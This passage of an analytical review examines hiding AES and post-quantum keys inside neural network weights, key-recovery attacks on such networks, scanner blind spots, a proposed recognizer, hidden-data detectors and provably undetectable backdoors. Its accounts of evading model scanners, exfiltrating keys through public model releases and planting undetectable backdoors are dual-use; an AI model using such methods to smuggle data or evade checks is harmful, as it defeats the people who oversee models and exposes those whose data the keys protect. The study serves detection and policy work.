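On a graph, the result would zigzag between 0 and 1, because each new unit reverses the line's direction. The fourth unit has no effect until the sum passes 3. AES needs sums of up to 7, which requires more units in the same pattern.

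### How a key bit becomes a bias

In each round, AES also XORs every bit of the message with a bit of the key, which flips the message bit if the key bit is 1 and leaves it unchanged if the key bit is 0.

Campbell combines this with the parity calculation. To flip the result, the network reverses the signs of the weights and adds 1:

- for a key bit of 0, the weights are 1, −2, 2 and −2, and the bias is 0
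- for a key bit of 1, the weights are −1, 2, −2 and 2, and the bias is 1

For example, if the sum is 3 and the key bit is 1, the calculation is −3 + 4 − 2 + 0 + 1 = 0. With a key bit of 0, the result is 1. In general, if *p* is the parity and *k* is the key bit, the output is (1 − 2*k*)*p* + *k*.

The bias is always equal to the key bit, so the 128 biases of a layer spell out a complete key. The example key in FIPS 197 begins 00 01 02 03. Campbell writes the smallest bit of each byte first, so the first 32 biases are:

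00000000 10000000 01000000 11000000

AES uses eleven round keys, one before the first round and one in each of the ten rounds. The first is the original key, and AES calculates the others from it. All eleven appear as biases in Campbell's network, so someone who knows the design can read the original key from the first layer without breaking any encryption.

### The rest of the cipher

AES also replaces each byte using a fixed table, in which 00 becomes 63 and 03 becomes 7b. Campbell's network has a unit for each of the 256 possible bytes. Each unit computes 1 minus the number of bits in which the input differs from the unit's byte.

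If the input is 03, it matches the unit for 03 in every bit, so that unit outputs 1. The byte 02 differs from 03 in one bit, so its unit outputs 0. The byte 00 differs in two bits, which gives −1, and ReLU turns that into 0. Only the unit for 03 is active, and its weights to the next layer produce the bits of 7b.

Two steps remain in most rounds. ShiftRows moves the bytes into a new order, which a layer can do with weights of 0 and 1. MixColumns replaces each bit with the XOR of five or seven bits. One layer adds up those bits, and the next computes whether each sum is odd and applies the key.

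The complete network has 30 linear layers: one to apply the original key, three for each of the first nine rounds, and two for the last round, which has no MixColumns step. It needs a minimum of about 6.7 million parameters. The version that Campbell tested has 38.7 million because, to keep the code clear, some layers are larger than they need to be.

The smaller version would be about 0.1% of the size of a language model with 7 billion parameters, so a large model has plenty of room for a cipher. However, Campbell's network only performs AES, and Campbell hasn't shown that someone could build the cipher into a language model's normal calculations while keeping the model working.

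The network only encrypts, but in AES-GCM, a common way of using AES on the internet, the recipient also runs AES in the encrypting direction to recover a message.

Campbell estimates that a network for decrypting with ML-KEM-1024 would need about 50 million parameters, but hasn't built one. From this and a similar estimate for ML-DSA, Campbell argues that post-quantum keys are easier to hide than AES keys, partly because the network needs fewer parameters per bit of the key. That measure favors long keys, and the whole ML-KEM network would be about seven times as large as the smallest AES network.

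### How Campbell checked the network

Campbell compared the network's output with published examples and with an ordinary AES program.

| Test | Cases | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Round keys in the FIPS 197 example | 11 | 11 |
| Encryption example in FIPS 197 | 1 | 1 |
| Four sets of examples from NIST's AES validation suite | 284 | 284 |
| Random pairs of a key and a message | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Random pairs again, using 32-bit numbers | 10,000 | 10,000 |

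A result counted as correct only if every bit matched. No test could cover all 2¹²⁸ keys, but Campbell also gives a mathematical proof that each step of the network follows AES. The code is public, and anyone can repeat the tests in about 15 minutes on an ordinary computer. The proof and the tests are convincing evidence that the network computes AES exactly.

Campbell overstates the test with 32-bit numbers by calling it evidence that the network would survive the quantization people routinely apply to models, which often leaves only 8 or 4 bits per weight. The network's weights are small whole numbers, which a 32-bit format stores exactly, so the test could hardly have failed. Such weights might also survive rounding to 8 or 4 bits, but Campbell didn't test this.

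Further training quickly breaks the cipher. In another experiment, Campbell trained the network for a single step, and it no longer encrypted the FIPS 197 example correctly. The small changes had grown as they passed through the layers.

The key would survive that step, though. With Campbell's settings, no weight or bias could change by more than 0.00001. A bias of 1 would still be at least 0.99999, so anyone could round it back to 1 and read the key.

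### Inputs that aren't bits

Anyone who downloads Campbell's network can look at its biases. Gerault and colleagues instead studied attackers who can send inputs to a network and see its outputs but can't see the key, as could happen with a model that a company runs on its own servers.

Ordinary AES software accepts only bits, but a neural network can also process an input of 0.3 or −7. Gerault and colleagues found that such inputs can reveal the key. Suppose a network calculates the XOR of an input *x* and a key bit *k* as ReLU(*x* − *k*) + ReLU(*k* − *x*). This gives the right answer for bits, but it also gives answers for the numbers around them:

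| Input | Result if the key bit is 0 | Result if the key bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The attacker sees only the final output, after the rest of the network has scrambled this result, but identical results at this stage still produce identical outputs. The attacker therefore sends −0.1 and then 0.1, keeping the other inputs the same. The key bit is 0 if the two outputs match and 1 if they differ.

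This lets the attacker find the 128 key bits one at a time, whereas trying every possible AES-128 key would take up to 2¹²⁸ attempts. The attack always worked in tests by Gerault and colleagues. One run of their published code recovered a full key from 512 pairs of inputs.

Gerault and colleagues also found an attack on the replacement table that works even when inputs are restricted to the range from 0 to 1. In their network, small changes to a byte don't affect the output if the table turns that byte into 00, which it does only for 52. The attacker tries different message bytes until small changes stop affecting the output. The XOR of the message byte and the key byte must then be 52, which reveals the key byte. For example, a message byte of 53 would mean the key byte is 01. With 256 possible values for each of 16 bytes, the attacker needs at most 4,096 tries.

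Kim (2026), in *Assessing Geometric Security of AES Neural Realizations*, tested a similar attack on networks for AES-128, AES-192 and AES-256, and reports recovering all 1,000 random keys used.

### A defense and its weakness

Gerault and colleagues also designed a defense. Extra layers at the start turn inputs below 0.33 into 0 and inputs above 0.66 into 1. A ReLU network can't jump from 0 to 1, so inputs between those limits still become fractions. Other layers force the whole output to zero whenever this happens. The researchers proved that unusual inputs then reveal nothing to an attacker that ordinary bits wouldn't. In their benchmarks, the defense slowed encryption by only 0.3% to 2.8%.

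The proof assumes that the network calculates with perfect precision. When Schneier posted the research, one commenter objected that computers can't represent every real number. *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography* (Kim and Lee, 2026) has since shown that this limitation matters for security.

A simple example shows how limited precision can cause errors. The defense subtracts 0.33 and 0.66 from the input, finds the difference between the two results and multiplies it by 3. An input of 100 should give about 1. But a computer that keeps only three digits rounds 99.67 to 99.7 and 99.34 to 99.3. The difference is then 0.4, and the result is 1.2, which is neither 0 nor 1.

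Kim and Lee found an input that the defense fails to turn into a bit, and used it to recover the key of a protected AES-128 network in 128 queries. The attack worked in all four number formats they tried, from 16 to 64 bits, so higher precision doesn't prevent it. They can block the attack by forcing every input into the range from 0 to 1 before the defense rounds it. Nobody has yet proved that the whole design is secure on a real computer.

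They also attacked an unprotected AES-256 network. An AES-256 key consists of two round keys, and finding the second took about 550 billion (2³⁹) queries. Kim and Lee write that earlier attacks had recovered only the first round key. This appears to conflict with Kim's claim of full key recovery for AES-256, although the two papers may assume different kinds of access to the network.

The defense wouldn't protect a secret key in an open-weights model, because anyone can examine the weights. A developer who published a model that used a secret key to decrypt its inputs would be publishing the key too.

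### Legitimate cryptography in model files

A company that keeps its weights private could build a cipher into its model's first few layers, so that customers can send encrypted data that only those layers decrypt. In a benchmark by Gerault and colleagues, decrypting 10,000 blocks of data took 11 milliseconds. The language model GPT-2 Large took 539 milliseconds to run, so decryption would add about 2% to the running time.

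A network could also check a digital signature on its input and refuse to work if the signature is invalid. The check needs only a public key, so finding that key in the weights wouldn't reveal a secret. The check would offer limited protection in an open-weights model, because a user could alter the weights to remove it.

More commonly, developers encrypt the weights themselves to stop people from copying a valuable model. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CryptoTensors*, propose an extension of the safetensors format for this. It works as follows:

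1. The developer's software encrypts each chosen tensor with its own random key.
2. It encrypts those keys with a master key and stores the encrypted keys in the file's header.
3. It adds the rules for who may use the model, and signs the header.
4. An authorized user's software checks the signature, obtains the master key from a separate service and decrypts the tensors.

The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 has 291 tensors, so a fully encrypted copy would contain 291 encrypted keys, one for each tensor. A search tool might report all of them, but they would be useless without the master key, which isn't in the file. The header also describes the encryption, whereas someone smuggling a key would have no reason to declare it.

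CryptoTensors is a prototype, but Zhu and colleagues note that companies already encrypt models in other ways. OpenVINO and Windows ML, two systems for running models, can run encrypted models, and Tensorizer, a format from the cloud company CoreWeave, can encrypt weights.

Encrypted weights look like random numbers, so a reviewer without the master key can't check them for a hidden key or cipher. CryptoTensors lets a developer encrypt only some tensors, so a model on a public registry could have some parts that anyone can examine and others that only authorized users can.

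## What the scanner test showed and how much the gap matters

On May 7, 2026, Campbell tested two open-source scanners, Picklescan 1.0.4 and ModelScan 0.8.8, on the AES network, and neither detected the key in its weights.

### Five files and ten scans

Campbell made five files and scanned each one with both tools at their default settings:

- the AES network, saved once as a pickle file and once in safetensors
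- a harmless network of the same shape with random weights, saved in the same two formats
- a small malicious pickle file that runs an operating system command when someone loads it.

After the AES network was saved in either format, Campbell could still read the key from the first layer's biases, and the network still encrypted the FIPS 197 example correctly.

| File | Picklescan | ModelScan |
|---|---|---|
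| AES network, pickle | No findings | No findings |
| AES network, safetensors | No findings, but a warning that it couldn't read the file as a pickle | "No issues found!", though it had skipped the file |
| Harmless network, pickle | No findings | No findings |
| Harmless network, safetensors | Same as for the AES network | Same as for the AES network |
| Malicious pickle | Critical | Critical |

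The results for the malicious file show that both scanners were working. But ModelScan's message about the safetensors files is misleading, because the tool can't read that format. Campbell discovered this only by using an option that lists skipped files.

An automated script might detect the skipped files from the scanner's exit code. The documentation for Protect AI's *ModelScan* lists code 0 for a completed scan that found nothing and code 3 for a run without any supported files. Campbell doesn't report the exit codes. If a folder held one pickle file and ten safetensors files, the scan would presumably end with code 0, and the script would treat all eleven files as clean.

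The scanners therefore examined the AES network only in its pickle version. They looked for dangerous instructions, but the instructions for rebuilding a block of numbers are the same whether or not the numbers contain a key. This result was predictable from the documentation. Picklescan's is titled *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*.

The harmless networks added little because no scanner flagged the AES network. If one had, its results on the harmless networks would have shown whether it was reacting to the key or just to an unusual model.

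### What the test leaves open

Campbell accepts that both tools worked as intended and calls the result a gap in coverage, not a defect. The test didn't include the Hugging Face Hub's checks, which would have required uploading the files to a private repository. The Hub uses Picklescan, so that check would probably give the same result, but the outside scanners could give different ones.

Based on their public descriptions, Campbell expects commercial scanners to miss the key too, and names JFrog's Xray among them. JFrog lists safetensors among the formats Xray accepts, and its listed capabilities include identifying models and detecting licenses and malicious models. None of these is a search for keys, but only a test would show whether Xray finds the key.

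A more important omission is ModelAudit, an open-source scanner that does examine weights. According to Promptfoo's *ModelAudit Scanners*, it looks for units whose weights are unusually large or differ greatly from those of other units in the same layer. It can do this for safetensors files, but it skips large language models by default. The tool's package page, *ModelAudit*, also advertises that it searches weights for API keys, tokens and credentials.

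ModelAudit probably wouldn't have identified the AES key either. In the last layer of Campbell's design, each of the 128 units has exactly 128 weights of 1 or −1, and the rest are 0, so no unit has larger weights than another. The comparison between units might raise an alarm, because no two units in that layer have a similarity score above 0.5, which is below ModelAudit's default threshold of 0.7. (A score of 1 means that two units' weights follow the same pattern.) But units with random weights would score close to 0, so the harmless network would raise the same alarm. The search for credentials looks for recognizable patterns, which a row of zeros and ones doesn't have.

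ModelAudit handles unread files better, since it is supposed to report gaps in its coverage instead of a clean result. Its maker, Promptfoo, compared it with ModelScan 0.8.5 in June 2025 and found that ModelScan could analyze only 6 of 11 test files. Promptfoo chose the files, so the exact share means little, but Campbell had the same problem with safetensors.

### Responses to the preprint

Campbell notified Hugging Face, Protect AI and CISA on May 8, 2026, and the paper appeared the next day as a preprint that had not gone through peer review. Such short notice is easier to defend here than it would be for a flaw that attackers could exploit, because there was nothing to patch and Campbell didn't ask for a fix by any date.

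The notice about Picklescan may have gone to the wrong people. Campbell describes Hugging Face as the tool's maintainer, but Protect AI and the preprint's own reference list credit Matthieu Maitre with building it.

None of the three organizations appears to have replied publicly, though they may have done so privately. No one seems to have published an attempt to repeat the test or a paper citing the preprint. This silence is weak evidence for or against the preprint's claims, since a maintainer could accept them and still consider the problem outside the tool's purpose.

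Other researchers have raised the broader problem without referring to Campbell. In the abstract of a November talk published by OWASP (2026), the speakers point out that signatures and AI bills of materials don't show what is inside the signed weights. They built a backdoor of only 136 kilobytes that fits between two blocks of layers in Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a language model for security work. They have therefore added a hidden function to a real language model, which Campbell hasn't done with AES, although their backdoor isn't a cipher.

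### The argument for adding weights to the federal inventory

Campbell wants federal agencies to search model weights for cryptography, as they already do with software libraries and other programs. The argument has three premises:

1. Weights can store a key or compute a cipher.
2. Current reviews and inventories don't look for either.
3. Public copies of a model last, so anyone who knows the hiding method can recover the key years later.

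The AES network proves the first premise. The second holds for the two scanners and the main procurement texts, although ModelAudit shows that some tools have started to examine weights. The third also holds, because nobody can take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

But the conclusion doesn't follow from these premises alone. Many files can hold a key, including photographs and spreadsheets, and agencies don't search all of them. Campbell would also need to show that keys in weights are likely enough, or harmful enough, to justify searching for them. The preprint doesn't estimate the likelihood or claim that any model in use contains such a key.

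The inventory also has a different purpose, which is to find algorithms that a quantum computer could break so that agencies can replace them. Replacing the algorithm doesn't help if the key has leaked. Suppose an agency moves from RSA to ML-KEM and an employee then hides the new private key in a public model. The algorithm would still resist a quantum computer, but anyone who found the key could decrypt the agency's messages on a laptop. The agency's key management staff would need to replace the key.

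Campbell could reply that OMB, in its June 2026 instructions, asks for an inventory of all cryptographic assets, with no exception for weights. Executive Order 14412, the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), is narrower, because its rules for cryptographic bills of materials cover only cryptography that hardware or software uses. The AES network uses its key, but nothing uses a key hidden in the spare bits of a chatbot's weights, so a strict reading of the order would leave out the kind of key that is easiest to hide.

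### How far the comparison with recorded data holds

Campbell compares publishing a key in weights to "harvest now, decrypt later". In both cases the exposure begins immediately, even if nobody exploits it for years. Exploiting a published key, however, doesn't require a quantum computer.

| | Recorded encrypted data | Key hidden in public weights |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker has now | The encrypted data | A file that contains the key |
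| What the attacker still needs | A large quantum computer | The hiding method, and something the key unlocks |
| What the owner can do | Nothing about data already recorded | Replace the key, which protects only later data |

Whether the two are equally serious depends on what the key protects. The comparison works well for a key that encrypts an archive. Suppose a law firm uses one AES key for its archive from 2026 to 2030, and an employee hides that key in a model published in 2027. The firm changes the key in 2031. Someone who stole a copy of the archive in 2028 could still read it in 2040, because that copy is still encrypted with the old key. If the firm had used a different key each month, one leaked key would expose only a month of documents.

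The comparison fails for signing keys, which Campbell includes. A signing key can't decrypt anything, and a thief can use it to forge signatures only until the owner replaces it and users stop trusting the old one. A stolen password or API key likewise stops working once its owner changes it.

Most web traffic would also be safe. Modern secure connections agree on a new temporary key each time, so a website's long-term private key can't decrypt traffic recorded earlier.

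A recovered key can open messages from before the leak, and Campbell argues that this makes keys more dangerous than other hidden data. A key that leaks by email carries the same risk.

### Simpler ways to leak a key

Anyone who hides a key in a model must already have the key, and could pass it on in much easier ways. An AES-128 key is 32 characters long in hexadecimal. A leaker could memorize it, write it on paper or read it over the phone. Hiding it in a model requires access to both the key and the weights, and many employees who have one don't have the other.

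The threat is also hard to see when the supplier is an outside company. If a foreign developer hides its own key in its model, an agency that downloads the model hasn't lost any secrets. The people at risk are those whose data the key protects, and they may never have used the model.

The case for concern is stronger when the leaker is an insider at a closely monitored organization. A weapons laboratory might search bags, block memory sticks and record emails, yet approve the public release of a model as routine. Campbell describes this as moving a secret out of a protected environment through the model's normal distribution. A model could also carry many keys, since ten thousand AES-128 keys take up 160 kilobytes, or 0.001% of a 16-gigabyte model.

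A public model also protects the recipient, who downloads the same file as everyone else. No email or payment has to connect the leaker and the recipient at the time of the leak. They do have to agree on the hiding method beforehand, and an investigator might find evidence of that contact. But Campbell points out that they need to agree only once. After that, every new version of the model could carry the latest keys.

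Public copies also help because they last. An employer that finds a suspicious message may be able to delete it before anyone reads it. If it finds a key in a popular model, it can take down the original but not the copies on other people's machines.

None of these advantages is unique to models, since an insider could also hide keys in the photographs on a public website or in a software release. But models have more spare room than most files, and people are less likely to notice small changes in them. That makes models a good hiding place for an insider who already works on releasing them, but probably not the first choice for anyone else.

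### Whether post-quantum keys are easier to hide

If post-quantum keys are easier to hide than AES keys, as Campbell claims, the government's move to post-quantum cryptography would make the problem worse. The claim rests on size estimates, because Campbell hasn't built a network that hides post-quantum keys.

The most detailed estimate is for a network that decrypts with ML-KEM-1024. Much of the work is in the number-theoretic transform, a step that speeds up polynomial multiplication.

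| Part of the network | Campbell's calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One transform | 8 stages × 128 operations × 10,000 parameters | About 10 million |
| All the lattice arithmetic | Forward and inverse transforms, plus multiplication | About 30 million |
| Hashing | 5 to 10 runs × 2.4 million parameters | About 20 million |
| Total | | About 50 million |

An ML-KEM-1024 private key has 25,344 bits, so the network would need about 1,970 parameters per bit. The AES network needs at least 6.7 million parameters for 128 bits, or about 52,000 per bit. Campbell concludes that ML-KEM is about 26 times more efficient.

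The total is probably too low. Thirty million parameters are enough for about three transforms, but decrypting with ML-KEM-1024 takes 14, and a plain feed-forward network can't reuse one transform's weights for the next. Fourteen transforms would bring the total to about 160 million parameters. Campbell also acknowledges that each operation might need 50,000 parameters instead of 10,000. In that case the network would have about 720 million parameters, which would still fit in a 7-billion-parameter model but take up about a tenth of it.

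The estimate for SLH-DSA, the hash-based signature scheme, contradicts the rest of the calculation. Campbell gives it about 2 million parameters in total, less than the 2.4 million allowed for a single run of the hash function in ML-KEM, even though making one SLH-DSA signature requires many thousands of hash calculations.

A bigger problem is the choice to measure size per bit of the key. About half of an ML-KEM-1024 private key is a copy of the public key and its hash, which aren't secret. NIST's standards also let the owner store just a short seed, from which software can regenerate the whole key. The seed is 64 bytes for ML-KEM and 32 bytes for ML-DSA. Using those sizes with Campbell's own totals reverses the ranking:

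| Algorithm | Estimated parameters | Per bit of the full key | Per bit of the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 6.7 million | 52,000 | 52,000 (the key has no shorter form) |
| ML-KEM-1024 | 50 million | 1,970 | 98,000 |
| ML-DSA-87 | 70 million | 1,790 | 273,000 |

Neither measure says much about how easy a network is to hide, which depends more on its total size.

Campbell also argues that a lattice-based network would be harder to recognize, because its designer could arrange the calculations in more ways. This is plausible, but nobody can check it until someone builds such a network.

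If a key is simply stored in the weights, a longer key is, if anything, harder to hide. Storing an AES-128 key in the last bits of weights changes up to 128 weights, while storing a full ML-KEM-1024 key changes up to 25,344. Both numbers are tiny next to 7 billion weights, and a leaker who stored the seed instead of the full key would need only 512. Post-quantum keys are therefore about as easy to hide as AES keys, which is enough for the rest of Campbell's argument.

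### Where a search would be most useful

Agencies would have to fit a search of model weights into a program that is already behind. GAO found that they lacked testing plans and processes for identifying the necessary funding. Some of the program's other work can't wait. The NSA has warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later, DiMolfetta reports. By contrast, an agency can usually replace a model by downloading another one.

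Kelley (2026) reports in *OMB issues instructions for agency migration to quantum-proof encryption* that the agencies are to switch their systems in phases. Model weights could reasonably come late in that order, after the systems that protect long-lived secrets.

Rules for federal contractors may offer a cheaper first step than having every agency scan every model. The White House order calls for a proposed rule by March 2027 that would require certain contractors to accept reports of cryptographic vulnerabilities in their systems. A researcher who found a key in a contractor's model might then have somewhere to report it.

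The insider threat is also a reason for the organization that employs the insider to examine a model's weights before releasing them. That organization has more to lose than an agency that downloads a model with someone else's key in it, and by the time the agency downloads the model, the key is already public.

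## Methods for finding cryptographic content in weights and their limits

An organization that wants to check a model before releasing it needs a tool that can recognize a key or cipher among billions of numbers. Campbell has designed one, called a recognizer, but hasn't built it. It would look for evidence in the arrangement of the layers, the relations between weights and biases, and the way parts of the model respond to inputs.

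### What the recognizer looks for

A cipher repeats the same steps in rounds, so a network that computes one repeats the same group of layers. In the AES network, the round keys are in every third layer from 0 to 27, and then in layer 29. The last gap is shorter because AES skips a step in its final round. The recognizer would compare each model with a library of such patterns. The library could also cover other ciphers, hash functions and post-quantum algorithms.

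Repetition alone is weak evidence of cryptographic content, because a language model also repeats one group of layers dozens of times. Campbell thinks the AES pattern is unlikely to occur by accident but that less distinctive patterns might.

The biases are stronger evidence. In the AES network, a key bit of 1 sets a bias to 1 and also reverses the signs of the weights in the same row, so someone who saw only the weights could predict every bias. There is no reason to expect ordinary training to produce such a match. If a layer had 128 random biases of 0 or 1, the chance that all of them matched the signs would be 1 in 2¹²⁸.

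The recognizer could also test what part of a network does. Changing one bit of a message changes about half the bits of a good cipher's output, or about 64 of 128 for AES. The software would enter pairs of messages that differ in one bit and count the changes in the output. If the network appears to implement AES, a reviewer could also read the biases as a key, encrypt a message with ordinary AES software and compare the two outputs. An exact match would make it almost certain that the network implements AES.

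Knowing which part of a large model to test is harder. A model with 32 layers has 528 runs of consecutive layers, and a cipher might use only some of the units in each layer, so there are far too many combinations to try them all.

### From a model file to a CBOM entry

The recognizer would examine each model when it arrives, as malware scanners do now. The AES network would pass through four stages:

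1. **Ingestion.** The software reads the tensors and works out the order of the layers. A safetensors file gives each tensor's name and shape but not how the tensors connect, so the software would also need the model's configuration or code.
2. **Structural matching.** The software compares the layers with its library and finds the AES pattern.
3. **Parametric analysis.** It gives every layer a score for two-valued biases that match the signs of the weights. The eleven layers with round keys should score highly.
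4. **Functional probing.** It tests the suspected part with pairs of inputs and finds that about half the output bits change.

The result would go into a cryptographic bill of materials (CBOM) as a new type of entry, `parameter_resident_cryptographic_content`. With invented values, the entry for the AES network might look like this:

```json
{
  "artifact_id": "sha256:2cf24dba...",
  "recognizer_version": "1.0.0",
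  "scan_timestamp": "2026-12-05T10:00:00Z",
  "signature_class": ["structural", "parametric", "functional"],
  "layer_indices_flagged": [0, 3, 6, 9, 12, 15, 18, 21, 24, 27, 29],
  "candidate_primitive": "AES-128",
  "confidence": 0.99,
  "entry_signature_algorithm": "ML-DSA-87",
  "entry_signature_value": "..."
}
```

"Signature" has two meanings here. The signature class is the kind of evidence the recognizer found, while the last two fields hold the digital signature of whoever ran the scan.

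Readers can learn from the entry which layers to search for the key, even though the entry doesn't contain the key itself. If the model is public, that could be enough for a stranger to find the key, so the key's owner should replace it before anyone publishes the entry.

The format also has no way to record a clean scan, because every entry must name at least one kind of evidence. A model without an entry may have passed the scan or never been scanned. Campbell's description of the entry includes the version of the pattern library, but the list of fields leaves it out. Without the version, nobody can tell which ciphers the scan could have found.

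### What the recognizer would miss

Nobody knows how often the recognizer would raise false alarms or miss a cipher. Campbell wrote a test for the match between biases and signs as part of a fine-tuning experiment, but reports no results for ordinary models and suggests measuring these error rates on the Hugging Face Hub.

Campbell expects quantized models to cause false alarms. Quantization leaves fewer possible values for each number, so some layers may have biases that take only two values. Requiring the biases to match the signs as well should clear most of these layers, but that also needs testing. Even if the recognizer wrongly flagged only one model in a thousand, a scan of the Hub's 3.27 million repositories would produce about 3,300 false alarms.

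The recognizer runs input-output tests only on parts that the earlier stages have flagged, so a cipher that got past both stages would never reach those tests. This conflicts with Campbell's claim that the tests would still work if a supplier who knew about the recognizer disguised the layer pattern and the biases.

The recognizer isn't designed to detect a key that the network doesn't use, because such a key has no rounds, matching signs or outputs to test. The same is true of a password that a language model has memorized. The recognizer would therefore miss the kinds of cryptographic content that are easiest to put in a model, deliberately or by accident.

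Campbell compares the pattern library to that of an antivirus program, which can't detect a new kind of malware until someone has described it. Reviewers could rescan old models whenever the library grows, since the public copies would still exist. By then the key might have been exposed for years, but its owner would at least learn that it needed replacing.

### Whether fine-tuning removes the evidence

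Many models on a registry are fine-tuned copies, so a useful recognizer has to work on those too. Campbell tested this by training the AES network further and checking during the training whether the network still encrypted correctly and whether the biases still matched the signs.

The cipher failed after one training step at a learning rate of 0.00001, where the learning rate controls how far each step moves the weights. It failed whether the training changed all the layers, only the eleven with round keys, or only the other nineteen. The match between biases and signs lasted much longer.

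| Learning rate | Most that a weight or bias could move in 100 steps | Match between biases and signs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.001 | Still there after 100 steps |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | Still there after 100 steps |
| 0.01 | 1 | Still there after 100 steps |
| 0.1 | 10 | Gone at step 5 |

The middle column follows from Campbell's cap on the size of each step. It shows that the results for the two lowest rates were nearly certain in advance, because a weight of 1 can't become negative by moving 0.1. The result at 0.01 is more informative because some signs could have changed. At 0.1, a bias could move by up to 0.5 in five steps, enough to make a 0 indistinguishable from a 1.

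Campbell calls this good for defenders because the recognizer could find traces of a cipher that no longer works. But the biases are the cipher's key, so a thief who knows the design can also read them as long as they are clear enough for the recognizer.

Campbell trained the network on an artificial task, outputting only zeros for random inputs. Real fine-tuning pushes the weights in particular directions, which might damage the pattern sooner or barely affect it. Campbell acknowledges both possibilities in one passage but in another calls the test a worst case for the pattern, which the experiment doesn't support.

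Campbell also fine-tuned with the simplest method, while developers usually use methods that adapt the step size for each weight. The network performed only AES. A more realistic test would put a cipher in a language model, fine-tune the model on a real task, and run the same check on ordinary models for comparison.

### A search of Apple's models

*Harvesting Apple's Orchard* comes closest to a search of real models for keys. The researchers collected 1,137 model artifacts from software for iPhones, iPads, Apple TVs and Macs, and found no key material in the parts of the weights they sampled.

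The study's main aim was to find out whether Apple encrypts its models, not to find keys. Its software tested whether each block of weights looked like ordinary numbers. It read up to 4,096 numbers from a sample, trying seven starting positions, and accepted the block if at least 95% were finite and their spread wasn't enormous.

| Result of the sampling | Blocks of weights |
|---|---|
| Ordinary numbers | 284 |
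| Too small to test | 37 |
| Not recognized | 366 |
| Total | 687 |

More than half the blocks were therefore unreadable to the sampling test, and the researchers used other software for those. The test also has no result that identifies a key. A short key among ordinary weights might not affect the result, and a block that failed would only count as unrecognized. The researchers describe no separate test for keys. Their finding is a reason to think that Apple doesn't leave obvious keys in its weight files, but it is almost no evidence against a carefully hidden key.

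### Detectors of hidden data

Researchers have tested other detectors on models in which they hid data themselves. Unlike the Apple study, these tests have a known right answer for each model.

In *Model X-Ray*, Gilkarov and Dubin (2024) turned model weights into pictures by splitting each 32-bit weight into four bytes and using each byte, a number from 0 to 255, as the brightness of a pixel. They shrank the pictures to a fixed size and trained a small neural network to tell pictures of clean models from pictures of models with hidden malware. The software classifies a new model by checking which group its picture resembles more.

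An earlier detector had needed about 40,000 training examples. Gilkarov and Dubin needed six. They also tested the detector on types of networks it hadn't seen in training, as a registry would have to. On image-recognition networks with up to 10 million weights, the best version at each level did as follows:

| Bits changed in each 32-bit weight | Share of all bits | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 55–65% |
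| 3 | 9% | 60% |
| 4 | 13% | 70% |
| 5 | 16% | 80% |
| 6 or more | 19% or more | Perfect |

Guessing would score 50%. On larger networks, accuracy was at least 70% from 6 bits up and perfect from 16 bits up.

Gilkarov and Dubin also tried the detector on MaleficNet, which hides malware in a different way. The best version scored 80%, but the test included only 3 clean models and 13 altered ones. The researchers also picked that version after seeing the results, so the figure could easily be too high.

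This approach might help a registry find large pieces of malware, but it is unlikely to find a key. A network with 10 million 32-bit weights has 320 million bits, and an AES-128 key would take up 0.00004% of them. The mildest change in the study, one bit in every weight, alters about 78,000 times as many bits as the key contains. Each pixel in the shrunken picture also represents about 4,000 bytes of weights, so the key's 16 bytes would barely affect the picture.

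The study covered only image-recognition networks with 32-bit weights. Most people download language models with 16-bit or smaller weights, which have fewer spare bits. Gilkarov and Dubin leave such models for future work.

A newer detector, described in *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026), works on language models, but it looks for models trained to leak a 32-bit secret through their answers. It measures how easily a simple statistical model can extract hidden information from the language model's internal calculations. It raises an alarm only if the result is unusual in every layer it tracks, with limits set for a 5% false-alarm rate. In tests on five open-weights models, altered models scored well above the originals. An unused key in the weights doesn't affect a model's answers, so this method would have nothing to measure.

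Other methods look for hidden triggers, or backdoors. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until an input contains a particular pattern. TrojAI, a US intelligence research program, has run many rounds of tests in which teams try to detect such models. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), no detector met the default standard in an August 2024 round on networks that recognize Windows malware.

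The evaluators then relaxed the standard. They lowered the required probability that a detector scores a tampered model above a clean one to 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5. They also raised the limit on a second measure, which penalizes confident mistakes, to 0.75. A detector that answered "50%" every time would score 0.69 and pass that part. Tampered models that performed well on normal data seemed harder to detect, which is worrying because a careful attacker would want that performance.

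### What it means for a backdoor to be undetectable

Better detectors may improve on these results, but in some cases no practical detector can succeed. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first precise definitions of an undetectable backdoor and proved that such backdoors exist.

Suppose a coin toss decides whether a reviewer receives an honestly trained model or one with a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can identify which model the reviewer received noticeably more than half the time, the rate expected from guessing. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, which excludes trying every possible key.

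There are two versions of the definition, depending on what the reviewer can see:

- With black-box access, the reviewer can enter inputs and see the outputs, as with a model that a company runs on its own servers.
- With white-box access, the reviewer also has the complete model, including its weights. This is the situation with an open-weights model.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that someone can add a black-box undetectable backdoor to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nearly all modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

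This backdoor responds only to inputs with a valid digital signature, so a reviewer can't trigger it without the attacker's private key. But the signature check is in the weights, and Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) note in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that someone who inspects the weights can easily find it. The check is cryptographic content, so a recognizer with the right pattern in its library might find it too.

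The white-box results are more troubling for open-weights models, but they cover only simple networks. One applies to Random Fourier Features, a method that passes the input through random cosine functions and trains only the final layer. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer using this method can produce a backdoored model that reviewers can't tell from an honest one, even if they have the weights and all the training data.

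That proof assumes that certain lattice problems are hard. The attack Anthropic published in November 2026 doesn't directly undermine the proof, because the attack exploits the extra structure of particular lattices and the proof relies on lattices in general.

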